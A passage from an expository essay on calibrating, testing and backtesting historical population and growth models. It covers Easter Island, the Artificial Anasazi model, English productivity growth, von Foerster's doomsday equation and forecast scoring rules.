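| 0.00001 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4,074 |
| 0.000005 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the last row, people who used to spend 80% of their labour on harvesting now gather too little to replace themselves, even from an untouched forest.

Determining which row is right requires evidence from outside the population record. Brander and Taylor based β on such evidence and chose α so that a household on a fully forested island could feed itself with about a fifth of its labour.

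In most failures of identification, the competing parameter sets fit slightly differently, but noise in the record hides the difference. A modeller can check for this by fixing one parameter at a series of values, retuning all the others each time, and plotting the best fit for each value. The plot for β would be a flat line.

### Households in Long House Valley

The Artificial Anasazi model simulates the ancestral Pueblo maize farmers of Long House Valley, Arizona, from AD 800 to 1350. It is agent-based, meaning it follows each household separately instead of describing the whole population with an equation. The modellers wanted to know whether environmental change could explain why people abandoned the valley around 1300. Archaeologists have estimated the number of households in the valley in each year.

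Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and listed its main parameters. A household has five members, needs 800 kg of maize a year and farms one plot. In the north of the valley, a plot's basic yield is 821 kg in a normal year, 617 kg in a severe drought and 1,153 kg in a very wet year. The program multiplies this yield by soil quality and a number called the harvest adjustment, then adds random variation.

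If a plot can no longer feed its household, the household moves to the nearest suitable free plot, or leaves the valley if there is none. Every household dissolves at age 30. From age 16 until then, it has a 12.5% chance each year of splitting, and the new household takes a third of the stored maize.

Some parameters that the historical record does not determine are defaults, already set when someone opens the program. A user who leaves the two-year limit on storing maize unchanged is still making an assumption about storage. Other parameters are constants with no stated uncertainty. *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* lists five people and 800 kg as single numbers without ranges, though the modellers may have had good reasons for choosing them.

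Rules that exist only in the code are the hardest to spot. In the published description, households eat their maize month by month and split when a daughter turns 15. The program works in whole years, and Janssen followed the program. Someone who rebuilt the model from the published text alone would have built a different one.

### What produced the match

Dean and colleagues' first version, published in 2000, put far too many households in the valley. In 2002 Axtell and colleagues cut the harvest adjustment from 1.0 to 0.6, raised the random variation in harvests from 0.1 to 0.4, and let households differ in lifespan and fertility. Their best run followed the archaeological curve closely.

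Janssen tested how much of this match came from the households' behaviour by comparing the full simulation with a much simpler estimate, which counts the plots able to feed a household each year and assumes that the valley held that many households. With both versions calibrated, the rules for moving, splitting and dying added "only a modest improvement". Most of the match came from the harvest adjustment and the harvest variation, which together determine how many households the land can support. On one of his two measures of fit, calibration gave the same values for these two parameters, 0.56 and 0.4, with and without the household rules.

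This is probably because, at the default values, a well-fed household produces nearly two new ones before it dissolves, so the population can double every 25 to 30 years. Over five and a half centuries, that is fast enough to fill the usable land soon after each improvement in the climate. The number of households then stays close to the number of usable plots under almost any rules.

In 2010 Stonedahl and Wilensky searched for better parameter values with a genetic algorithm, which tries many random settings, keeps the ones that fit best, and recombines them over many rounds. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020) reused the results in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*. The search raised the harvest adjustment by 14%, from Janssen's 0.56 to 0.64, but it also raised the food need by 16%, from 160 to 185 kg per person, so the ratio of harvest to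 need is almost the same in both calibrations.

Only this ratio determines whether a plot can feed a household. Multiplying both numbers by the same factor changes nothing in the simulation except the effect of the maize that households start with. The record therefore gives a fairly good estimate of the ratio but barely constrains either number. A forecaster who used 0.64 for another valley with a separately measured need of 160 kg would overstate the ratio by about 16%.

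The historical record doesn't determine the households' rules either. Gunaratne and Garibay kept the parameters within 5% of Stonedahl and Wilensky's values and searched for a better rule for choosing a new farm. They ran 20 searches, each with 50 candidate rules over 100 rounds. The rules could use factors such as distance, soil, water, last year's yield and the neighbours. Under the original nearest-plot rule, the lowest error anyone had reached by tuning the parameters was 733.6. The best rule from each of the 20 searches had an error between 687 and 755, and 15 of these rules beat 733.6. If these figures are square roots of the summed squared errors, as their size suggests, they correspond to an error of roughly 29 to 32 households in a typical year.

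Gunaratne and Garibay concluded that farmers looked for good soil and for company, not simply the nearest plot. But the rules that won their searches contradict each other. Some send farmers to the best soil, some to a different part of the valley, and two, on Gunaratne and Garibay's reading, to the farthest plot. The rule of moving to a different part of the valley won four separate searches with errors from 715 to 753, a range more than half as wide as that of all 20 winners.

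Three rules that Gunaratne and Garibay designed from these results fit better than the original over 100 runs each with randomly shifted parameters. This is evidence against the nearest-plot rule, but it doesn't establish which rule should replace it. They didn't test the rules against the locations of the houses, which might have distinguished between them.

The model's match to the household counts is still fair evidence that food supply limited the population for much of the period. The harvest adjustment multiplies every year's yield by the same number, so it mainly affects how many people the valley can hold and has much less effect on when the population rises and falls. That timing comes largely from the climate record, which researchers reconstructed without using the household counts.

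The real valley emptied around 1300, but in the simulation a smaller number of households stay because there is still enough good land for them. The original modellers inferred from this that the environment alone didn't drive everyone out. That inference assumes the calibrated harvests are also about right for the last decades. If they are, the final households must have left for reasons missing from the model, perhaps because their neighbours had already gone.

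A later extension in the model library CoMSES Net adds more realistic birth and death rates, as well as migration between the valley and nearby Black Mesa. Migration makes the model more plausible but creates another identification problem, because the number of households can rise through births or through newcomers, and the yearly count gives only the total.

### Easter Island without a collapse

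Archaeologists have good evidence that Long House Valley emptied, but the collapse of Easter Island (Rapa Nui) that modellers tried to reproduce may never have happened.

Brander and Taylor wanted their model to reproduce a population of about 10,000 around 1400, 3,000 in 1722 and 2,000 in 1774. The two later figures came from European visitors. The peak was a modern estimate, often attributed to W. Mulloy, and other estimates ranged from 7,000 to 20,000. The model starts with 40 settlers in about AD 400 and peaks at about 10,000 some 900 years later. It then gives 3,800 people in 1722 and 3,400 in 1774, which Brander and Taylor took as tentative support for their explanation. Nobody had directly observed the island's catastrophe, but economists went on to study how conflict, customs and technology might worsen or soften the cycle behind it, as Dalton, Coats and Taylor recount in *Economics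 and the Easter Island Metaphor*.

In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who were probably born before the slave raids and smallpox of the 1860s. A population crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations, so they could look for the collapse in these genomes. They estimated that the breeding population was smallest around the time of settlement and then rose steadily. They also simulated histories with a second crash in the 1600s. Crashes that left only 10 to 50% of the population didn't match the genomes.

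Their test doesn't exclude smaller falls in population. In Brander and Taylor's model, 38% of the peak population is left by 1722. A fall of that size is within the excluded range, but the model's decline takes about four centuries, and the test simulated sudden crashes. The DNA is therefore strong evidence against the popular story of a catastrophe in the 1600s and somewhat weaker evidence against Brander and Taylor's slower decline.

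In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024), Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues questioned whether the island had ever fed a large population. Islanders had added stones to poor soil to keep it moist and fertile, and the researchers trained a program to find these rock gardens in satellite images. The program found 0.76 km² of them, while an earlier survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1 km². The researchers calculated that sweet potatoes from these gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people. Their average estimate with other foods included was about 3,000, which matches the visitors' reports.

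That calculation appears to be wrong by a factor of ten. An area of 0.76 km² is 76 hectares, but the conversion from gardens to people uses 760. Binghamton University, where two of the researchers work, gives the area as around 180 acres, or 73 hectares, so the smaller number is probably right. The gardens would then have fed at most about 390 people. Since visitors reported several times as many, most of the food must have come from elsewhere, and the area of the gardens can't show how large the population once was. Smithsonian Magazine's *Easter Island Did Not Collapse From Overuse of Resources After All* reports a different objection from the archaeologist Christopher Stevenson, who thinks the survey missed many gardens and so underestimates the population.

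The estimated date of settlement has also changed. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues put it at about 1250, some 850 years later than Brander and Taylor did. If the 1998 model starts in 1250 with every parameter unchanged, it gives between 2,200 and 2,600 people in 1722, depending on whether it runs in ten-year steps or continuous time. The population is still growing then and doesn't peak until about 2150. The model therefore fits the visitors' figure of 3,000 about as well without a collapse before 1722 as it did with one.

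Even with the later start, the model doesn't match the record. More than 90% of the forest and soil would remain in 1722, when the real island had no large trees. The population would also grow by about 0.9% a year at first, while Moreno-Mayar and colleagues found that growth above 0.3% fitted the genomes poorly. People may not have been the only cause of the deforestation. Introduced rats eat palm seeds, and *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* describes their part in the deforestation as still contentious. Brander and Taylor's equations don't include rats, so a modeller who calibrated them to the loss of forest would have to attribute all of it to people or to the palms' slow regrowth.

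### Varying the parameters

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output depends on its parameters. The modeller first lists every number and rule that could have been different, including those found only in the code, and uses outside evidence to give each a plausible range. The modeller then chooses the output that matters, such as the long-run population, and records how it changes as the parameters are varied.

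The simplest method is to change one parameter at a time. The table shows how this affects the long-run population in Brander and Taylor's model, with αβ treated as a single harvest rate. Their own values are in the middle.

| Harvest rate αβ | σ = 5% a decade | σ = 10% a decade | σ = 15% a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 8,704 | 4,074 | 0 |
| 0.000004 | 7,396 | 4,792 | 2,188 |
| 0.000005 | 6,333 | 4,667 | 3,000 |

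The effect of the harvest rate depends on σ. With the other parameters at mid-range values, changing the harvest rate only moves the population between 4,074 and 4,792, so a modeller who tests only this case might conclude that the rate hardly matters. If σ is 15%, the rate determines whether the population dies out or reaches 3,000, and if σ is 5%, a higher rate reduces the population. Brander and Taylor proved that, in general, a higher harvest rate raises the long-run population only if more than half of the maximum stock remains.

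Stonedahl and Wilensky found that interactions between parameters matter a great deal in the Artificial Anasazi model. Earlier checks had examined parameters one at a time, so they used a genetic algorithm to search for the *worst* fit with all parameters kept within a 10% range around their calibrated values. The search found population histories very different from the historical record. It also exposed a small coding error.

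Variance-based methods change all the parameters together and divide up the resulting variation. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an output *Y* and a parameter *X*ᵢ, they are

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad T_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_{\sim i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where *X*₋ᵢ, written with a tilde in the formula, stands for all the other parameters. The first-order index *S*ᵢ is the share of the variance that the parameter causes on its own, averaged over the others. The total index *T*ᵢ also includes its interactions with them.

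Suppose the nine combinations in the table are equally likely. The row averages are 4,259, 4,792 and 4,667. The harvest rate's first-order index is the variance of these averages divided by the variance of all nine results, which is only 0.8%. The column averages run from 7,478 down to 1,729, which gives σ a first-order index of 86%. The remaining 13% comes from the interaction between the two parameters and counts toward both total indices. The total index is therefore about 99% for σ and about 14% for the harvest rate, or about 17 times the harvest rate's first-order index.

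With many parameters, a full grid has too many combinations, so modellers sample from them. The indices also depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If someone could measure σ exactly, the harvest rate would account for all the remaining variation in this example.

Sobol indices show which parameters matter, but not which values are compatible with the past. To find those values, a modeller decides in advance how closely a run must match the record, keeps every parameter set that passes, and runs each one forward. The forecast is the whole range of results, not just the result from the best fit. In the example with the 30% limit on harvesting, the range runs from extinction to 4,792 people, although every set fits the record perfectly.

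A model can produce a very wide range of results before the modeller discards any parameters. *Constraining the population size estimates of the pre-Columbian Casarabe Culture* simulates a mound-building people in the Bolivian Amazon with 40 sampled sets of parameters. Peak populations ranged from 1,000 to 270,000, and four more sets passed 500,000 so quickly that the runs couldn't finish. The paper also includes a separate estimate of the smallest workforce needed, and the lowest peak was far below it. A check like this can narrow the range without a population record.

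Easter Island shows how much it can matter whether modellers report one fit or many. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* used radiocarbon dates as a guide to the island's past population. A simple model, in which climate and palm cover limited the population, fit this record well, including several declines that the paper describes as demographic collapses.

*Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* fits four population models to the same kind of evidence. Approximate Bayesian computation draws parameter values from plausible ranges, simulates the data for each set and keeps the sets that come closest to the record. The paper reports that the four models could not be confidently distinguished and that forest loss might have had a positive or a negative effect. The ups and downs in the dates were no larger than sampling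 error and the conversion of radiocarbon ages to calendar years would produce. There were too few dates to tell whether the effects of climate and forest were small or just hard to detect. But none of the four fitted models had a collapse before Europeans arrived, so the uncertainty about the parameters did not affect that result.

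## Growth models fitted to the Industrial Revolution and to world population

Researchers can compare Easter Island with other Polynesian islands. The Industrial Revolution is harder to compare with other cases, because every country that industrialised after Britain had an industrial country to copy. A model that reproduces the British take-off therefore matches a single event. A model fitted to world population also matches a single case, since there is only one world.

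### Why England was first

Historians have explained England's lead in the Industrial Revolution by its farming, its science, its shortages of timber and labour, and the personality of its people. Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1977, argued that we can't know why England came first. He imagined a regression that explains the date of the decisive inventions by a list of possible causes. The regression needs an error term for chance, and with only one observation we can't separate the effect of chance from the effects of the causes. He gave the example of Walsall, a small football club that once beat Arsenal 2–0 in the FA Cup. That result doesn't show that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches.

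The inventions he had in mind were the spinning jenny and the water frame, which mechanised cotton spinning. Both were technically simple, and French inventors came very close to inventing the jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. According to figures Crafts quotes, income per head rose by 27% in France and 29% in Britain between 1700 and 1780.

The fact that England industrialized before France is only weak evidence that it was more likely to do so, as a Bayes factor shows. Suppose one historian thinks England was three times as likely as France to industrialize first, and another thinks they were evenly matched. England's success had a probability of 75% on the first view and 50% on the second, so the Bayes factor is 1.5 in favor of the first. A reader who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the first a probability of 60%.

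Crafts separated the question "why England?" from the question "why the eighteenth century?". If people across Europe were looking for better ways to spin yarn, and there was a 3% chance each year that one of them would succeed, the chance of a breakthrough within a century was about 95%. The timing would then be easy to explain even if luck determined which country came first. He did not claim that the Industrial Revolution was pure chance, or that France had been more likely to lead it.

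One reply is that French industry was slower to take up new methods in the nineteenth century. Crafts answered that an early success makes later ones more likely, and that France was by then catching up with an established leader after a long war. David Landes objected in 1994 that such a large change must have had large causes. Another possible reply is that the Industrial Revolution didn't depend entirely on two machines. If it was a run of inventions in many industries, and the later ones didn't follow from the first, England's lead looks less like luck.

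The most useful reply relies on evidence from before the take-off. Robert Allen argues that English wages were high and English coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour and burned coal were profitable in England but not elsewhere. Anyone can check wages and coal prices without knowing which country industrialised first, although Allen did know. Crafts himself later took such explanations seriously and reviewed several of them in *Industrialization* (2014).

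### Six centuries of English wages

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, ask a narrower question, which is when productivity started to grow in England. Productivity here means how much the economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. The simplest version of their model is

$$Y_t = A_t\,Z^{\alpha}L_t^{1-\alpha}$$

where *Y* is output, *A* is productivity, *Z* is the fixed amount of land and *L* is the number of workers. The exponent α measures how much production depends on land. If employers pay workers what one more worker adds to output, then in logarithms (lower-case letters)

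$$w_t = \varphi + a_t - \alpha\,l_t$$

where *w* is the real wage and φ is a constant. More workers on the same land push wages down, and higher productivity pushes them up. Once α is known, wages and population together give productivity.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α at 0.70 from the Black Death, by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s. With that value, losing a third of the population raises wages by about a third without any change in productivity. Between 1300 and 1630, England's population fell by half and recovered, while wages rose and then returned almost exactly to their starting level, so productivity can't have changed much. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

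The data are averages for 62 decades, from the 1250s to the 1860s. The wages are those of unskilled building workers, and the population figures before 1540 come from the records of villages and manors. The full model adds capital, with its own exponent β, and an equation for population:

$$n_t - n_{t-1} = \omega + \gamma\,(w_{t-1} + d_{t-1}) + \xi_t$$

Here *n* is the logarithm of population, *d* is the logarithm of days worked per worker, ω is a constant, γ is the response of population growth to income, and ξ stands for plagues and other shocks.

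Some important dates in the model are assumptions. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that productivity growth changed in 1810, and that land's exponent was constant until the 1760s and could change afterwards. They estimated the growth rates, γ and the date of one earlier change in productivity growth, somewhere between 1550 and 1800. They also estimated the later path of the exponents, using figures on land rents and capital that start in 1760. From then on, population and capital grew very fast but rents rose only modestly, so the model implies that land was becoming less important, with its exponent falling from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. The table shows productivity growth per decade in four versions of the model.

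| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added, exponents constant | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Land's exponent can fall after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Same, with changing days of work | 0% | 3% | 6% |

In every version of the model, growth most likely began around 1600, well before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which some economists credit with starting growth by making property secure. But the date is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. In the simplest version, the probability that growth began before 1680 is 73%.

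The estimated rate after 1810 depends much more on the model than on the data. Estimates also changed between drafts, from 4% a decade for 1600 to 1810 in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) to 3% up to 1760 and 6% afterwards in a later draft of the paper.

The assumption that land's exponent started falling only in the 1760s is doubtful. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to coal-fired steam engines, which supplied energy without fields or forests. But according to the energy figures they reproduce, coal already provided half of the energy used in England and Wales in 1700, up from about a tenth in 1560. If coal was reducing the need for land in the seventeenth century, some of the 2% growth after 1600 reflects that structural change rather than productivity. Something changed in about 1600, but the model can't show how much of it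 was productivity, because the calculation includes rents and capital only from 1760.

The paper also reports that the version with changing days of work reproduces most of England's population growth from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. This is an in-sample result, because the calculation uses the actual wages and days worked, and γ was estimated from the same six centuries of data.

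Models with different mechanisms also produce a take-off. In the model of Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017), one sector uses a fixed supply of wood and another uses coal at a fixed price, and whether an industrial revolution happens depends partly on how scarce wood is at the start. In Staley and Berg's (2012) model, learning by doing produces a rapid transition between two steady growth rates, as it slowly becomes easier to substitute industrial goods for farm goods. It is hard to tell from one take-off which explanation is right.

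### From replacing land to replacing labour

An essay on an online forum applies the results of Bouscasse and colleagues to artificial intelligence. It describes the Industrial Revolution in two stages. From 1600 to 1800, towns and early industry grew, but the shortage of land held them back. Then steam power let the economy replace land, and growth took off. The essay argues that labour is the scarce input today, so AI that replaced labour quickly could have a similar effect.

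The essay acknowledges limits to the comparison. Labour's share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s, whereas land's importance in England fell by about half in a century. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland, and people may still be needed to build and supply AI systems, to do work that complements them, or to work in fields such as health care. The essay concludes that current data are little help in judging how close such a take-off is. It recommends measuring how much labour goes into AI's whole supply chain, from chip design to electricity, which its author believes nobody has seriously tried.

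It overstates one point, however. According to the essay, replacing land would have been enough to cause the explosive growth even without other gains in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues say only that it explains much of the increase. In their model, the wage that the economy tends towards in the long run is

$$\bar{w} = \frac{\mu}{\alpha\gamma} + \text{constant}$$

where μ is the rate of productivity growth. If μ is zero, the value of α makes no difference to this wage, because population growth eventually uses up the gain. If productivity grows by 6% a decade, the long-run wage is four times its no-growth level when α is 0.49, and 18 times when α is 0.22. So at least for wages, the decline of land worked by making productivity growth more effective.

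Crafts's 2014 review describes a long delay before steam had any significant impact on productivity. This also fits poorly with the essay, which treats steam, structural change and rapid growth as closely aligned.

Even if the mechanism is the same, the English record shows only how fast one economy replaced land. A forecaster needs to know how fast AI will replace labour, which could be very different. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also use the Industrial Revolution as a yardstick, asking whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. They weigh nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. These objections concern AI, so the English data can't settle them.

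### Infinite population in November 2026

Other researchers treat the Industrial Revolution as part of a much longer acceleration. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a feedback between population and ideas. If each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, a population twice as large produces ideas twice as fast, so productivity grows at a rate proportional to population *P*. When living standards rise above the customary level, people have more surviving children, until the extra mouths bring living standards back down. Population therefore keeps pace with productivity, and its own growth rate is proportional to its size:

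$$\frac{dP}{dt} = c\,P^2$$

where *c* is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth the growth rate stays the same, but here it doubles whenever the population doubles. This is called hyperbolic growth.

The English data are too imprecise to test the early part of this story. Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues' best estimate for England before 1600 is zero, but their 95% range of −1% to 2% also includes 0.4%.

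The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had published a similar equation in *Science* in 1960. They thought that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so that larger populations might grow faster. Their equation leaves the strength of the effect open:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a\,N^{1+1/k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N^{-1/k} = \frac{a}{k}\,(t_0 - t)$$

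The quantity on the left of the second equation falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at a definite date, *t*₀, when *N* becomes infinite. With *k* = 1, two population figures are enough to calculate *t*₀. The world had about 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 1950, so 1/*N*, with *N* in billions, fell from 0.625 to 0.4 in 50 years. At that rate it would reach zero 89 years after 1950, in 2039.

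Von Foerster and his colleagues used 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ, and found the best fit by least squares:

$$N = \frac{179\ \text{billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

The model typically deviated from the data by about 7%. The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke. The stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

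The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the formula did well on data it had not been fitted to, and if anything its predictions were too low. Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The formula then quickly failed. Each doubling in it takes about half the time remaining before that date, so, as Shendruk (2026) describes in *Good news! The world won't end on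 Nov. 13, 2026*, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier, after peaking at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. It has since dropped below 1%, whereas the formula required nearly 4% by 2000. The change took longer to show in total population because the total had started above the curve. Tracking the growth rate would have revealed the problem about two decades before tracking the total.

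Growth slowed because half of Kremer's feedback stopped working. More people may still produce more ideas, but higher incomes no longer lead to more children. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the link between income and fertility had turned negative by the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries, perhaps because education became more valuable and women gained more say in marriage. That reversal was under way in some countries long before 1960, but a formula fitted only to world totals could not include it.

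Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the date to come true and was making a case that society would regulate its own numbers. The 1960 paper does say that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two millennia, and it calls for a "peoplo-stat" to hold it steady. But von Foerster and his coauthors also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and it is hard to read the whole article as a joke.

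The formula also does badly when run backwards, putting the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as its authors pointed out. It is also easy to adjust. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that moving the date to about 2100 and setting *k* to 1.17 gives a reasonably good fit too.

### Acceleration with chance added

David Roodman, in work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, built a version for world economic output in which chance plays a part throughout. Apart from the random shocks, the growth rate is

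$$g = s\,y^{B}$$

where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is anything above zero, output without shocks becomes infinite after 1/(*Bg*) years. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC. With current growth of 3% a year, that would leave about 60 years.

In Roodman's model, random shocks feed into later growth, so a lucky century makes the next one faster. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories instead of one curve. Roodman doesn't treat its projection of infinite growth as a literal forecast. He concludes that any system that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable, and that the human future could be an explosion or an implosion.

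He also used the model to test whether the Industrial Revolution was a normal part of the acceleration. Fitted to data up to 1700, the model gave only about a 10% probability that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was, which is mild evidence that something new had happened. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a cruder comparison of the economy's size with its doubling time, in which the Industrial Revolution is almost exactly on trend.

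Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined the data and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does. Farming societies ran on muscle, wood and wind, and most of their people were poor and uneducated, so the shift to industry could have changed how growth works.

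In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted the complaint about the data. He showed that the evidence for accelerating growth depends heavily on the population in AD 1. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. The usual estimates put growth over those 10,000 years at about 40-fold, so growth must have accelerated. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, that rate would have given about 100-fold growth over the same 10,000 years, which is too close to 40-fold to be much evidence of acceleration when the data are this poor.

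Christiano did not accept the conclusion. He argued that if the old data are worthless, readers should rely on what seemed likely beforehand, and that continuous acceleration is a simpler hypothesis than separate growth rates for foragers, farmers and industry. He added that a model with three constant rates fits very poorly to the data since 1500, which are better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of constant rates, and that crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, gave population a one-off boost in the same period. Christiano conceded that the slowdown of recent decades is unlikely under continuous acceleration.

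Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Kremer's version sets the exponent *B* to 1, but any *B* above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel's own regression on population up to 1700 put *B* between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's 1 and narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55, which is for output, but it includes zero and many positive values that imply an eventual explosion. Roodman also complained that most of this debate lacks an explicit account of the errors. Without one, any curve "fits", because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses.

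The two sides disagree less about the future than about the past. Robin Hanson, who modelled history as a series of separate growth phases, inferred that another very large change was likely within a century. Christiano's own summary of whether historical extrapolation points to a coming acceleration was "maybe, maybe not". That seems about right for output, given the data, but the population record since 1960 has already refuted the hyperbolic formula.

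### Where more cases could come from

Later industrialisers could buy British machines, hire British mechanics and copy British factories, so their take-offs were partly consequences of Britain's. Crafts warned that adding these countries to his imagined regression would still leave too few cases and too many causes that vary together. They are more useful for studying what happened after a take-off began. With data on wages, rents and capital for Germany and Japan, for example, a modeller could measure how fast land's exponent fell in each and get a first idea of how much that speed varies.

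Researchers can also test parts of a model separately. In 1609 Spain expelled the Moriscos, the descendants of its Muslim population, and Valencia suddenly lost many of its people. Eric Chaney and Richard Hornbeck found that its population recovered very slowly. This agrees with the weak response of population to income in England, even though the country and the kind of shock were different. It doesn't test a model's explanation of why growth began.

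Regions within a country offer many more data points. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that being near a coalfield made European cities grow faster, but only after 1750, as a model based on coal implies. But across the 85 départements of France in the late 1820s, the strongest predictor of industrial employment was the height of the population, a sign of health and ability. Water power was also important. Such comparisons can show which places gained most once the technology existed. The départements can't count as 85 separate industrial revolutions, though, because they shared a government and markets, and learned of the same machines at about the same time.

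Earlier accelerations are further removed from England. Bouscasse and colleagues point to long periods of prosperity in ancient Greece, Song China and the Dutch golden age, and say that modest productivity growth in their model could produce such episodes, but they haven't fitted the model to any of them. These episodes would be particularly valuable tests because none led to an industrial revolution, so a model that predicts one in Song China would be wrong.

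Farming began separately in several parts of the world, and studies of radiocarbon dates often show a surge of population with the start of intensive agriculture. Garfinkel wasn't sure this was a real test. If archaeologists recognise intensive agriculture partly by the surge, the two will appear together whatever the cause.

The cases Kremer found are probably the most independent. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been ahead in technology by 1500. Broadly they were, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If size made no difference, the five regions would have had a 1 in 120 chance of falling into the predicted order. But Kremer knew the order when he proposed the test. Larger regions also had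 more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on ideas.

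## Backtesting within the historical record

Kremer had five separate regions to compare. A modeller with only one long record can instead backtest the model by pretending that the record stopped at an earlier date. The modeller gives the model only what people knew at that date, then compares its forecast with what happened next.

The modeller picks a past date, calibrates the model on the data available at the time, and forecasts a fixed period ahead, say ten years. The modeller then scores the forecast against the outcome, moves the date forward, recalibrates on the longer record, and repeats until the record runs out.

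Kremer's hyperbolic model of world population is a simple example because it needs only two figures to make a forecast. Population was 2.5 billion in 1950 and 3.0 billion in 1960, so 1/*N*, with *N* in billions, fell from 0.400 to 0.333. In the model, 1/*N* falls by the same amount every decade, which gives 0.267 for 1970, or 3.75 billion people. The table repeats the calculation starting from each later decade and adds two benchmarks, which are simple rules that need no theory. All figures are in billions.

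| Forecast made in | For | Hyperbolic model | Same increase as last decade | No change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1970 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 1970 | 1980 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 1980 | 1990 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 1990 | 2000 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| 2000 | 2010 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 2010 | 2020 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |

The hyperbolic model misses by 0.28 billion on average. It does better than a forecast of "no change", which misses by 0.82 billion, but worse than "same increase as last decade", which misses by only 0.10 billion. "No change" is hard to beat when forecasting a share price, but very easy to beat for a population known to be growing.

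Recalibrating also reveals the model's error sooner. For 1980, the recalibrated model's population estimate was already 0.4 billion too high, while von Foerster's fixed formula still gave too low a figure.

### Scoring the whole forecast

The average miss doesn't measure how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two people in 1990 both expected 6.7 billion for 2000 and described their uncertainty with a bell curve, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 billion and the other 0.5 billion. They missed by the same amount, but the second gave the actual figure about 32,500 times as much probability. The logarithmic score reflects this difference. It is the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the forecast gave to the outcome.

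For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. With both scores, forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. That isn't true of accuracy, which only counts how often the forecast was on the right side of 50%.

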